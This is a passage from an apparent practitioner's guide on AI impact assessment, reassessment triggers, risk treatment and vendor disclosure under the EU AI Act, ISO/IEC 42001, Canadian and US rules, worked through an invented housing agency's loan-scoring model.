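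On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later explained that its usual tests and user trials had looked good, but that it had not tested for this kind of flattery before release. A supplier's good test results are therefore weak evidence that an update is harmless in a particular use. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because ChatGPT is its own product, but a vendor that builds on another company's model can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it.

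The housing agency might not hear about a new model. Under Article 25(4), the vendor and its supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. But Schnurr finds that the Act has few procedures for companies along the supply chain to tell each other about modifications. The agency should therefore ask for a contract that gives it 30 days' notice of any new model, a chance to test it first, and the right to stay on the old version in the meantime. If it can get only one of these, notice is probably the most valuable, because the agency could at least send more applications to caseworkers until it knew more.

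### Gradual changes and shifting populations

A system that keeps learning may never change enough at any one time to trigger a reassessment. Suppose the vendor retrains the loan model every month, and each retraining raises the share of older applicants below the cut-off by half a percentage point. If the agency compares each version only with the previous one and reassesses only after a change of more than two points, it will never reassess the model, even though the share will have risen by six points after a year.

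The solution is to compare every version with the one the agency originally assessed. A limit of five points would then trigger a reassessment in the eleventh month. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider something similar for conformity assessments, a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. He notes that this would add to the compliance burden. For an impact assessment, the burden should be light because the agency can run each new version on the same set of old loans.

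A change to one AI system can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's invented cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate surgical risk and a second to warn of deterioration on the ward. The second system sets stricter alarm thresholds for patients whom the first rates as high-risk. The first system's provider makes a recalibration that was included in its plan, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system may now work less well, because its provider tested it with the old ratings. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, if it tests the two systems together.

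The population an AI system is used on can change even when the software doesn't. Suppose a large factory near the housing agency closes, and the share of applicants without a job rises from 10% to 25%. Nobody has changed the AI system, so there is no substantial modification under the AI Act. The US definition doesn't clearly cover this case, because it refers to an "update" to the conditions of use, and nobody decided to make this change. But Vought requires monitoring designed to detect changes in the context and data, so a US agency should still notice. In the EU, the agency would have to review its DPIA if the risk had changed, and would have good reason to consider its FRIA out of date.

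Lenders often measure such shifts with the population stability index. They divide applicants into categories and, for each category, calculate:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is the sum of the results. In the factory example, people without a job add 0.137 and everyone else adds 0.027, so the index is about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift, so 0.16 is worth a closer look.

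The index is poor at detecting changes in small groups. If the share of pensioners without a credit history rose from 6% to 9%, the number at risk of an unfair score would rise by half, but the index would be only 0.013. The agency should therefore track the size of each vulnerable group separately. The index also measures only who applies, so it can rise even if the model treats the new applicants well.

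### Incidents, complaints and monitoring results

After an incident, a deployer may have to stop using the system before reassessing it. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and they must report serious incidents immediately. Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify even if no one is physically injured.

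The Act does not expressly require a new FRIA after a serious incident. But if the FRIA omitted the risk that led to the incident, its list of risks is plainly out of date, and a deployer could hardly consider it current.

In California, complaints can legally trigger a reassessment. FTI Consulting's *California Consumer Privacy Act* gives numerous complaints about a business's data practices as an example of a material change. Even where the law does not mention complaints, they can reveal harms that tests are not designed to find, such as a caseworker's habit of asking for documents the applicant has already sent. But the absence of complaints proves little, because people who do not know how the agency reached its decision have no reason to object to the model. The housing agency therefore takes a pattern reported by the debt-advice charity as seriously as several complaints from individuals.

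Monitoring can reveal problems that no single applicant would notice, but the agency first has to decide what to measure. It wants to know whether it wrongly refuses older applicants more often than younger ones. Repayment records cannot show this, since they cover only approved applicants. So each quarter it selects 100 older and 100 younger applicants at random. A second caseworker, who sees neither the score nor the first decision, reviews the file of everyone in the sample who was refused. A refusal counts as wrongful if the second caseworker would have approved the loan. This method can miss wrongful refusals if both caseworkers share a prejudice.

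The agency should count wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, not per 100 refusals. Suppose it refuses 50 of 100 older applicants, 10 of them wrongly, and 10 of 100 younger applicants, 2 of them wrongly. One refusal in five is wrong in both groups, so the rate per 100 refusals would show no gap, even though older applicants are five times as likely to be wrongly refused.

Small samples also produce false alarms. If the true rate in both groups were 6.5 wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more about once every five quarters, and a gap of ten or more less than once in a hundred quarters. If the agency reassessed only at a gap of ten, it would miss many real problems or respond to them late. It is better to read the files closely when the gap reaches five, since they may reveal a cause long before the statistics are conclusive.

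### Broad or narrow triggers

Broad triggers catch more problems but can produce a lot of routine paperwork. If the housing agency repeated the whole assessment after every monthly retraining, with two or three meetings each time as in the Catalan trials, its team would hold 24 to 36 meetings a year. People would soon start copying the previous month's answers and might miss an important change.

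Narrow triggers reduce reassessment work, but someone has to judge whether a change is minor, and that person is often the one who wants the update. Narrow triggers also tend to miss changes outside the software, such as a new group of applicants or a shortage of caseworkers.

Schnurr favours a fairly narrow reading of substantial modification, because frequent updates are normal in AI development and a broad reading could discourage companies from improving their systems. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and such companies would probably prefer narrow triggers. The argument is still a good one for conformity assessments, which can be expensive to repeat. It is weaker for a deployer's impact assessment, where a first check may take an analyst only an afternoon.

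The best compromise is to let a broad range of changes trigger a quick check but only a narrow range trigger a full repeat of the assessment, much as notified bodies do with certificates. Whoever does the quick check should record the result even if no further work is needed, so that a reviewer can later see whether the agency dismissed too many changes.

If the check reveals a problem, the agency must choose between a partial update and a full repeat. Schnurr explains that under EU product guidance, a company need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. A partial update is enough if the purpose and the affected groups are the same and the team knows which part of the assessment is out of date. The agency should repeat the whole assessment if the purpose or the affected groups have changed, or if a serious harm occurred that the team did not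 foresee. An unforeseen harm may mean that the way the team looked for harms was flawed, and correcting one entry would not fix that.

### The housing agency's triggers

The agency combines these ideas in a table. The "old loans" are the 2,000 past loans it used to test the model before launch, and the "assessed version" is the version its latest full assessment covered.

| Trigger | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Response |
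|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | Every September | Head of the loan programme | 30 September | Partial update; full repeat every third year |
| New or retrained model, including any model beneath the product | Every version gets a test on the old loans and sample documents | Data analyst | Before release | Record the result; full repeat if any group's share below the cut-off differs by more than 5 points from the assessed version |
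| New cut-off or new instructions for caseworkers | Any change | Head of the loan programme | Before the change | Partial update |
| New purpose or new group of applicants | Any change, such as loans to landlords or use of the score in debt collection | Compliance officer | Before the change | Full repeat |
| Shift in who applies | Stability index above 0.1, or a vulnerable group's share up by half | Data analyst | 30 days | Partial update; full repeat if the index exceeds 0.25 |
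| Gap in wrongful refusals between age groups | 5 per 100 applicants | Head of quality control | 30 days | Close reading of the files and partial update |
| Large or repeated gap in wrongful refusals | 10 per 100, or 5 in two successive quarters | Head of quality control | 60 days | Full repeat; a second caseworker checks all refusals in the meantime |
| Delay | More than 10% of low-scoring applicants wait over 14 days for a decision | Senior caseworker | 14 days | Partial update |
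| Complaints | Three about the same problem in a month, or one pattern reported by the charity | Compliance officer | 10 working days | Partial update if the complaints reveal a new harm |
| Serious incident | One | Agency director | Suspension on the same day | Full repeat before the agency uses the model again |
| Change in the law | New law, court ruling or official guidance on credit scoring | Compliance officer | 60 days, or before it takes effect if sooner | Partial update |

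No law prescribes these numbers, and another agency could reasonably choose different ones. The five-point limit for new versions, for example, equals six people in the group of 120 older borrowers without a credit history. A stricter limit would trigger a reassessment over differences of two or three people, while a much looser one could let the model treat a substantial part of the group worse without a reassessment.

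The agency should set the thresholds before it sees any live results. Once a quarterly report shows a gap above the threshold, managers who are short of staff will argue that the threshold should have been higher. They may be right, since the first thresholds are partly guesses. But the agency should wait until the annual review to change the threshold, give its reasons in writing, and still respond to the gap under the old threshold.

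## How do the findings lead to risk treatment?

Once the impacts have been rated, someone has to decide for each serious finding whether to change the system, add a safeguard, accept the harm or drop the project. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, the organisation works out measures for each risk. Canada fixes many of the measures in advance according to the system's impact level. The US federal government relies heavily on an official who signs to accept the risk.

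One of the housing agency's findings shows how these approaches differ. The pensioners whom the model underrated belong to a larger group of applicants with short credit histories, meaning less than three years of borrowing on record. The team takes 1,000 closed applications, 200 of them from this group, and has caseworkers decide them again with the model's score in front of them. A second caseworker then reviews every refusal blind, as in the quarterly checks. By this measure, the caseworkers wrongly refused 24 of the 200 applicants with short histories (12%) and 32 of the other 800 (4%).

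### Treatment under ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to plan a process for each step, and clause 8 requires it to carry that process out.

| Step | Planning | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4 | 8.4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2 | 8.2 | Risks in order of priority |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3 | 8.3 | Treatment plan, statement of applicability, accepted residual risks |

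The results of the impact assessment go into the risk assessment, which determines what needs treatment. The impact assessment therefore has to come before treatment, even though its clause is numbered last.

For each risk that needs treatment, the organisation chooses an option and works out which controls, or safeguards, it requires. It then compares these with the list in Annex A of the standard to check that it has not missed any. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the annex, grouped under nine objectives. The organisation can also add its own controls.

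The statement of applicability lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. Because the vendor develops the models, the housing agency could exclude some controls on model development but could hardly exclude the controls on suppliers.

The statement covers the whole management system, so it contains little detail about any single finding. An auditor could learn from it that the agency has a process for responsible use of AI, but not whether caseworkers wrongly refuse 12 applicants in 100 or 5. That error rate belongs in the treatment plan. Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to implement the plan, verify that it works, and revise any treatment that proves ineffective.

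Managers must approve the residual risks, but 42001 sets no limit on what they may accept. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. NIST, the US standards institute, has matched the standard's clauses on risk assessment and treatment to a part of its own framework that bases the amount of risk management on the organisation's "risk tolerance".

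This freedom makes it important how the team carries impact findings into the risk assessment, because 24 wrongful refusals would do very little harm to the housing agency itself. A risk assessment under 42001 also covers consequences for individuals, so it should treat the finding as seriously as the impact assessment did. But *AI Cards* (2024) points out that ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk without relation to potential harm to individuals, and a team that followed only that definition could rank the finding near the bottom of its list.

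ISO/IEC 42005 covers this step in two annexes, Annex A for use with ISO/IEC 42001 and Annex B for use with ISO/IEC 23894. Each is about two pages long, and neither contains requirements. According to the introduction to 42005, people who manage risk incorporate the foreseeable impacts on individuals and societies into the organisation's overall risk assessment. Under Clause 6.9, assessors also document measures against harm. An organisation that uses 42005 with either of the other standards could therefore end up with two lists of measures, one in the impact assessment and one in the treatment plan. It is better to keep a single list and refer to it from both documents.

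### What Article 9 requires of providers

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke sets out four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
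3. Evaluate other risks that appear in monitoring data after release.
4. Adopt appropriate and targeted measures.

It is more convincing to read the fourth step as covering the risks from all the steps, because the provision on choosing measures refers to the risks identified and evaluated in all of them. A literal reading would cover only the risks from the first step and leave out misuse.

The provider must consider measures in a set order. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate. It also gives deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. In choosing measures, it must consider what deployers are likely to know and the setting in which they will probably use the system.

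The loan vendor therefore could not just warn users about short credit histories if retraining would largely solve the problem. This order is sensible because a warning works only if a busy caseworker remembers it, whereas a better model helps every applicant. Article 10 also supports this order, because it requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as the loan model's do.

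After choosing measures, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters when several small risks fall on the same people. For example, a pensioner applying for a loan might face a slightly higher chance of a low score, a slightly longer wait and a form that is slightly harder to complete. Together, these might keep many pensioners from getting a loan, even if each would be acceptable alone.

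The provider must also test the system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. For instance, it could commit to showing with 95% confidence that the gap between two groups is below a certain size.

Article 9 does not define "acceptable", so the loan vendor makes that judgement itself, although a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

European standards could make the duty more precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the provider meets the matching requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reported in October that JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was still drafting these standards. The loan vendor therefore cannot yet rely on a harmonised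 standard for risk management.

ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption alone does not create the presumption of conformity. The Commission's research centre had earlier found both 42001 and 23894 insufficient for the Act, according to *AI Cards*. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, however, an organisation with a 42001 system should already have done much of the work. The two views are compatible because a management system gives the vendor responsible staff, regular reviews and records, but does not set a limit on wrongful refusals.

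### Does Article 27 weaken prevention?

Deployers have no equivalent of Article 9's order of measures. Apart from human oversight, the only measures they must describe under Article 27 are those they will take if risks materialise. How much this weakens prevention depends on where a risk comes from.

If the model causes the risk, the vendor has to deal with it under Article 9. But that duty excludes risks that the vendor cannot reasonably reduce through design or technical information, such as the agency's shortage of caseworkers in November. The agency could arguably satisfy Article 27 by describing how it will handle complaints about the resulting delay.

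The GDPR closes much of this gap. A DPIA must include measures to address the risks, and if a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. A complaints desk alone would therefore not be enough for the loan model.

Planning a response can also help with prevention. If the housing agency tries to write down how it would find and compensate people it wrongly refused, it may discover that caseworkers do not record their reasons in enough detail to identify those people. Still, people tend to answer only the questions on a form, so they will suggest fewer ideas for prevention if the questions cover only the response. Deployers should record both preventive measures and planned responses for every serious risk, whatever the final FRIA template requires.

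### Canada's fixed measures

In Canada, the impact level from the questionnaire determines which measures in Appendix C of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making apply. The table follows the Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The adopted text numbers its sections differently and may also differ in wording.

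| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice must also point to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
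| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Study of effects on different groups, with measures against the risks | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | General training for each role | As Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | As Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check quality and can override it | As Level I | People review the output and make the final decision | As Level III |
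| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | As Level I | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The proposal raised the minimum considerably, since an older version of the directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, required no notice, training or formal approval at Level I. Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and providing a way to challenge decisions. The Government of Canada also proposed that all departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and use these records to correct problems.

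The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows a new level only after a department completes a new questionnaire with updated information. Carrying out the measures does not lower the level, so a department cannot add a safeguard, declare the system safer and then drop the safeguard because the lower level no longer requires it.

The main advantage of fixed measures is that departments cannot bargain over them. A programme manager must arrange peer review even if they think it is a waste of time. Departments also know early what they will have to pay for.

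Most of the measures depend on the system's impact level, not on the assessors' specific findings. Suppose a federal department runs a loan programme in which a model approves high-scoring applicants automatically and caseworkers decide low-scoring applications. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, so the department could use automatic approval at Level II but not at Level III. The stricter rule would mostly add human decisions for people the model favours, and would do much less for those with short credit histories.

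Two of the measures do respond to particular findings. The Gender-based Analysis Plus, which covers age, disability, race and other characteristics as well as gender, must describe measures to address the risks it identifies. Peer reviewers report "major issues", which the Government of Canada says often require substantial changes before launch. Fixed measures are best seen as a minimum, to which a department adds whatever its own findings require.

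### A signature, or an end to use

US federal agencies must prepare risk mitigation plans when they test high-impact AI before deployment. A named official then signs to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the programme that uses the AI.

The signatory understands what the programme needs and will have to answer for failures. But the signatory usually wants the system to launch, and the people who bear the risk have not agreed to it. Canada's approach seems better because it requires more senior approval for riskier systems. Vought lets each agency decide how senior the signatory must be.

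Having an official sign to accept the residual risk makes it harder to spread responsibility across a committee. The signature is most useful if the text above it states the expected harm plainly. An official will probably think harder before signing under "about 24 homeowners wrongly refused each year" than under "residual risk: medium".

Besides the duty to "safely discontinue" non-compliant uses, Vought writes that agencies need a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and must stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The memorandum does not define "proper" or "appropriate", so the agency that wants the system largely decides when to stop using it.

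An agency also needs to be able to switch a system off safely. About 400 people apply for repair loans in November, and the housing agency's three caseworkers can each read about 50 files a month. If the agency suddenly switched off the model, it would have about 250 more applications than its staff could handle. An agency should work out before launch how it would manage without the system, and keep enough trained staff to do so.

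### Choosing measures for the loan model

The housing agency's team looks for the cause before it chooses a treatment, and finds that both the model and the paperwork need attention. In 15 of the 24 wrongly refused files, the caseworker recorded the low score as the main reason. In the other nine, the applicant had sent too little proof of income.

The team compares seven options. For the figures without the model, the second caseworker also reviewed the original refusals in the same 1,000 files.

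| Option | Wrongful refusals per 100, short history | Wrongful refusals per 100, longer history | Files to read in November | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model as delivered | 12 | 4 | 148 | Leaves the problem untreated |
| Do not deploy | 6 | 5 | 400 | 250 applications carried into December |
| Use the model only for longer histories | 6 | 4 | 176 | 26 applications carried into December |
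| Lower the cut-off for everyone | 8 | 3 | 100 | More loans that people cannot repay |
| Have the vendor retrain the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Launch ten weeks later |
| Ask all low-scoring applicants with short histories for bank statements | Probably below 12 | 4 | 148 | 52 people wait about 16 days longer |
| Warn caseworkers about the score | Probably just below 12 | 4 | 148 | Depends on busy people remembering |

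Not deploying is a serious option, and the city of Amsterdam chose it when it abandoned a model for screening welfare applications after a pilot. Compared with the old process, the housing agency's model as delivered would cause about five more wrongful refusals in November among the 80 applicants with short histories and about three fewer among the other 320. Without the model, however, 250 households would start December without an answer, and hiring two more caseworkers would still leave 150 of them waiting. The agency has to use its own judgment to weigh wrongful refusals against the weeks households spend in the cold, because there is no formula for comparing them.

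Lowering the cut-off would reduce wrongful refusals in both groups and save work, but the agency would also lend to more people who could not repay. On its old loans, the share of automatic approvals that ended in arrears would rise from 3 to 5 per 100. The true increase would probably be larger, because caseworkers had already turned away the riskiest applicants before those loans were made.

The team decides to try retraining first, in line with Article 9, which puts design changes first. The vendor offers to add energy bill records to the model. The team declines because a household with a failing boiler may have unusually high bills and could get a lower score for the problem the loan would fix. Adding the records would also require more personal data.

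Instead, the agency gives the vendor records of 900 older loans to people with short credit histories. None of these are among the 2,000 old loans the agency uses to test new versions, since a model tends to do better on cases it saw in training. The contract bars the vendor from using the records in products for other customers. Vought similarly advises US agencies to prevent vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express agreement.

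The team also wants better evidence of income, but collecting it would add to the delays the team is trying to reduce. Even after retraining, the team expects about 36 applicants with short histories to fall below the cut-off in November. If caseworkers asked all of them for bank statements, they might each wait another 16 days so that perhaps two could avoid a wrongful refusal. The team therefore limits the request to people whom the caseworker would otherwise refuse, about 14 in November. For them, a delay is better than a refusal, and the other 22 do not have to wait longer.

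Each of these requests takes about two hours, including a phone call to explain what to send. The team expects the retrained model to leave caseworkers with 132 files in November, 18 fewer than they can handle. At three hours per file, that frees 54 hours, enough for the 14 requests but not for a request in each of the 49 refusals expected across both groups. The agency plans to extend the requests to everyone in March, when fewer people apply.

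### Retest and residual risk

Before the retest, the team sets two limits. Wrongful refusals must not exceed 6 per 100 in either group, and the gap between the groups must not exceed 2 per 100. If the results exceed either limit, the agency will use the model only for applicants with longer credit histories and hire a temporary caseworker for the winter.

The team uses a different set of 1,000 closed applications, so that caseworkers do not recognise the files, but keeps the same mix of credit histories. The caseworkers first decide with the retrained model alone, and refuse 34 applicants with short histories. The team then phones these applicants and asks for bank statements from the time they applied. Twenty-eight can still provide them, and the team counts the other six as refused.

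| Setup | Short history | Longer history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as delivered | 12 per 100 | 4 per 100 | 8 |
| Retrained model | 7 per 100 | 4 per 100 | 3 |
| Retrained model with bank statements | 5 per 100 | 4 per 100 | 1 |

Retraining alone fails both limits, but adding the bank statements meets both. If the team had set its limits after seeing the results, it could easily have persuaded itself to accept a gap of 3 and saved the caseworkers 28 hours in November.

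The statistician who reviews the assessment has two reservations. First, with only 200 applicants in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 4 per 100, so the true gap could be twice the limit. The team would need about 2,200 applications from people with short histories, more than four years' worth, to show with 95% confidence that the gap is below 2 per 100. Second, the caseworkers in the test had no queue, and they may read less carefully in November.

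The agency cannot wait four years, so it adds a comparison of people with short and longer credit histories to its quarterly check of refusals. The vendor will also state in its instructions that scores are less reliable for people with short histories.

The agency receives about 2,400 applications a year, 480 of them from people with short credit histories. At the error rates in the retest, it would wrongly refuse about 24 of these people a year, down from about 58 with the model as delivered. It would also wrongly refuse about 77 people with longer histories, because that group is larger, even though its error rate is lower. A team that looked only at the gap between the two groups' rates could overlook these refusals.

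The agency director reads the assessment and the statistician's comments, and accepts the residual risk for one year. The decision goes into the risk register, a running list of risks with the measures and people responsible for each:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Caseworkers using the score wrongly refuse applicants with short credit histories more often than others |
| People affected | About 480 applicants a year and their households |
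| Causes | Few similar borrowers in the training data; reliance on the score; missing proof of income |
| Before treatment | 12 per 100, against 4 per 100 for others |
| Change in design | Vendor retrains the model on 900 older loans; data analyst checks the new version before launch |
| Control | Caseworker phones and asks for bank statements before refusing; senior caseworker checks compliance every month |
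| Information | Warning in the vendor's instructions; one-hour training session for caseworkers before launch |
| If harm still occurs | Second caseworker reviews a disputed refusal within five working days; corrected approvals go to the front of the repair queue |
| After treatment | 5 per 100, against 4 per 100 for others; true gap may be as high as 4 |
| Rejected options | No deployment; lower cut-off; energy-bill data; statements from everyone with a low score |
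| Side effect to watch | Longer waits for people asked for statements |
| Accepted by | Agency director, for one year, after reading the reviewer's comments |
| Condition for stopping | If the gap reaches 10 per 100, the agency stops using the score for this group |

The director's acceptance lapses after a year even if nothing has gone wrong. To renew it, the head of the loan programme must present the year's actual refusals, including refusals of applicants who never sent their bank statements.

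## What do customers, operators and affected people get told?

The housing agency now knows that its caseworkers wrongly refuse applicants with short credit histories more often than others, and that asking for bank statements first narrows the gap. Its managers, caseworkers and applicants need different parts of this information, because managers have to plan checks, caseworkers decide individual files, and applicants judge whether a refusal is worth challenging.

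### What a provider must tell its customers

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Paragraph 3, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, lists the minimum contents. The table matches the main items to findings from the loan case.

| Article 13(3) | Finding behind it | What the vendor could write |
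|---|---|---|
| (b)(i) Intended purpose | The agency might lend to landlords or use scores in debt collection | For owner-occupiers who apply for repair loans; not tested for other uses |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, and what affects it | Software can misread old, badly scanned pension letters | Error rates for clear and poor scans |
| (b)(iii) Foreseeable circumstances of risk, including misuse | In 15 of 24 wrongly refused files, the low score was the caseworker's main reason | Busy staff may refuse people without weighing the rest of the file |
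| (b)(v) Performance for specific groups | With the retrained model alone, wrongful refusals of 7 per 100 for short credit histories and 4 per 100 for others | Both figures, with the size of each group |
| (b)(vi) Input requirements | A third of applications arrive on paper, and the team first tested only online ones | Which fields staff must type in, and what happens if one is blank |
| (c) Planned changes | Retraining can shift errors from one group to another | How far each group's results may move before the vendor tells customers |
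| (d) Oversight measures | Bank statements prevented some wrongful refusals | Ask for statements before refusing someone with a short credit history |
| (f) Logs | The agency compares refusals every quarter | How to export each score with its date and model version |

The vendor must always state the system's accuracy, but it must give customers results for specific groups only "when appropriate". It would struggle to justify omitting them for credit scoring, but it could report only the groups it happened to test. The vendor employs no caseworkers, so it can report wrongful refusals only because the agency shared its results.

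Customers learn that a danger exists, but Article 13(3) does not require the vendor to give them its risk assessment, or to say which residual risks it judged acceptable and why. They therefore do not learn how hard the vendor tried to remove the danger.

Much also depends on the wording. The vendor's first draft says: "Performance may vary for applicants with limited credit information." This is true, but a customer could not act on it. The agency asks for a version with numbers and a task:

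> Scores are less reliable for applicants with less than three years of borrowing on record. One public lender tested this version on 1,000 past applications. Its caseworkers wrongly refused 7 in 100 applicants with short records and 4 in 100 of the others. When caseworkers asked for bank statements before refusing, the rate for short records fell to 5 in 100. Only 200 people in the test had short records, so the true difference may be larger. Ask for bank statements before you refuse anyone with a short record. Compare refusals for short and longer records every quarter, and tell us if the gap reaches 5 per 100.

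Annex A.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains four controls on information. Under these, an organisation works out what users need to know and tells them, gives outsiders a way to report harm, plans how to inform users about incidents, and records what it must report to other interested parties. The standard leaves the content to the organisation, so a certificate does not prove that the organisation's instructions contain any error rates. The channel for outsiders is a useful addition to Article 13 because the debt-advice charity could use it to tell the vendor directly about a problem it sees at several lenders.

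### From the instructions to the impact assessment and back

The agency needs the instructions for its own assessments. Article 27(1)(d) requires it to take the provider's information into account when it describes risks of harm in its FRIA, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the same information for its DPIA. Once the model is running, Article 26(5) requires the agency to monitor it based on the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. The provider can then correct the model or the instructions.

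Vague instructions can stop this exchange without anyone noticing. A lender that received only the vendor's first draft would not know which applicants to compare, so it would probably find no gap to report. The vendor might then take the lender's silence as a sign that no gap exists.

Another weakness is that Article 13 requires instructions to accompany the system but does not guarantee that a buyer sees them before signing. The agency should ask for them with the bids, while it can still choose another vendor.

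Deployers also have reasons not to report problems. An agency that reports a gap to its vendor creates a record of its own wrongful refusals. Under Article 26(5), banks count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the financial-services rules on internal governance. A vendor may therefore hear less from a bank than from a housing agency, although the bank probably scores far more people.

Vendors often cite trade secrets when they refuse to share information. Article 13 contains no exception for trade secrets, although other laws protect them. The agency can reasonably let the vendor keep its formula secret, but it should not accept secrecy as a reason to withhold error rates by group, which reveal little about how a model works.

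Organisations can also lack information when they put ordinary software to a high-risk use. Suppose the agency had bought a general office assistant and used it to score applicants. The agency would become the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 25(2) would normally require the original vendor to help with documents and testing. But that duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified, for example in its terms of sale, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency would then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them.

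### When the vendor depends on another company's model

A vendor that builds on another company's model can only tell customers what it knows about that model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. They worked with developers and compliance staff from a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the instructions cover the characteristics and limits of the input and test data. For a closed model, part of the evidence would have to come from a summary document written by the model's developer.

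The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it the information in Annex XII. Punzi and colleagues describe this as high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The fuller list in Annex XI includes training methods and the reasons for design choices, but it goes only to the AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides a standard documentation form that largely keeps this division between what companies and authorities receive.

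The written agreement between the vendor and the model's developer has to cover the rest. The AI Office may recommend template terms for such agreements, but it had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November. Punzi and colleagues point to substitutes, including a 2023 set of contract clauses for public buyers. A small vendor may have trouble getting a large model developer to accept any of them.

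Punzi and colleagues want companies like the loan vendor to have access to the kind of information listed in Annex XI. This would help with questions about training data and design, but less with the vendor's most practical problem, which is how often the model misreads a faint pension letter. A description of the training process would not reveal that. The vendor can find out by running a few hundred letters through the model, and it has good reason to, because Article 13 requires it to state the accuracy of its whole product. The paper does not show how many of the 488 questions a real company could answer, because the researchers have not yet tested the checklist with users.

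### How complete is vendors' documentation?

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the documents that vendors give to US state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about their AI product. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored how much each form disclosed, from 1 to 3.

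Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for use and limitations. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products. One form's claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" did not specify what the vendor tested or on whom.

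The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests, and some did not know what data had gone into the models they built on. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so vendors also treated the forms as advertising. Some buyers showed little interest in technical detail, including a finance specialist at a small city who cared about whether a product solved the problem.

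The study measured how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true. Vendors may be franker in Article 13 instructions, because these are compulsory and go to the customer, whereas the study's forms were voluntary and often public. Kuehnert and colleagues leave open, however, whether compulsion leads to better disclosure. Hundreds of public bodies had agreed on the same questions, yet most vendors left out the answers an impact assessor needs most, which is reason to doubt that a standard form can solve the problem of weak bargaining power.

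Public agencies often lack this information even about systems they already use. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their AI systems, such as what data the developers had trained them on.

Interviewees found the forms useful for starting a conversation. Kuehnert and colleagues advise buyers to ask further questions when an answer is thin, and to rely on trials, audits or their own tests for the rest. For example, if a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who reviews what, and how often the reviewers change the result.

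### Contracts and purchasing rules

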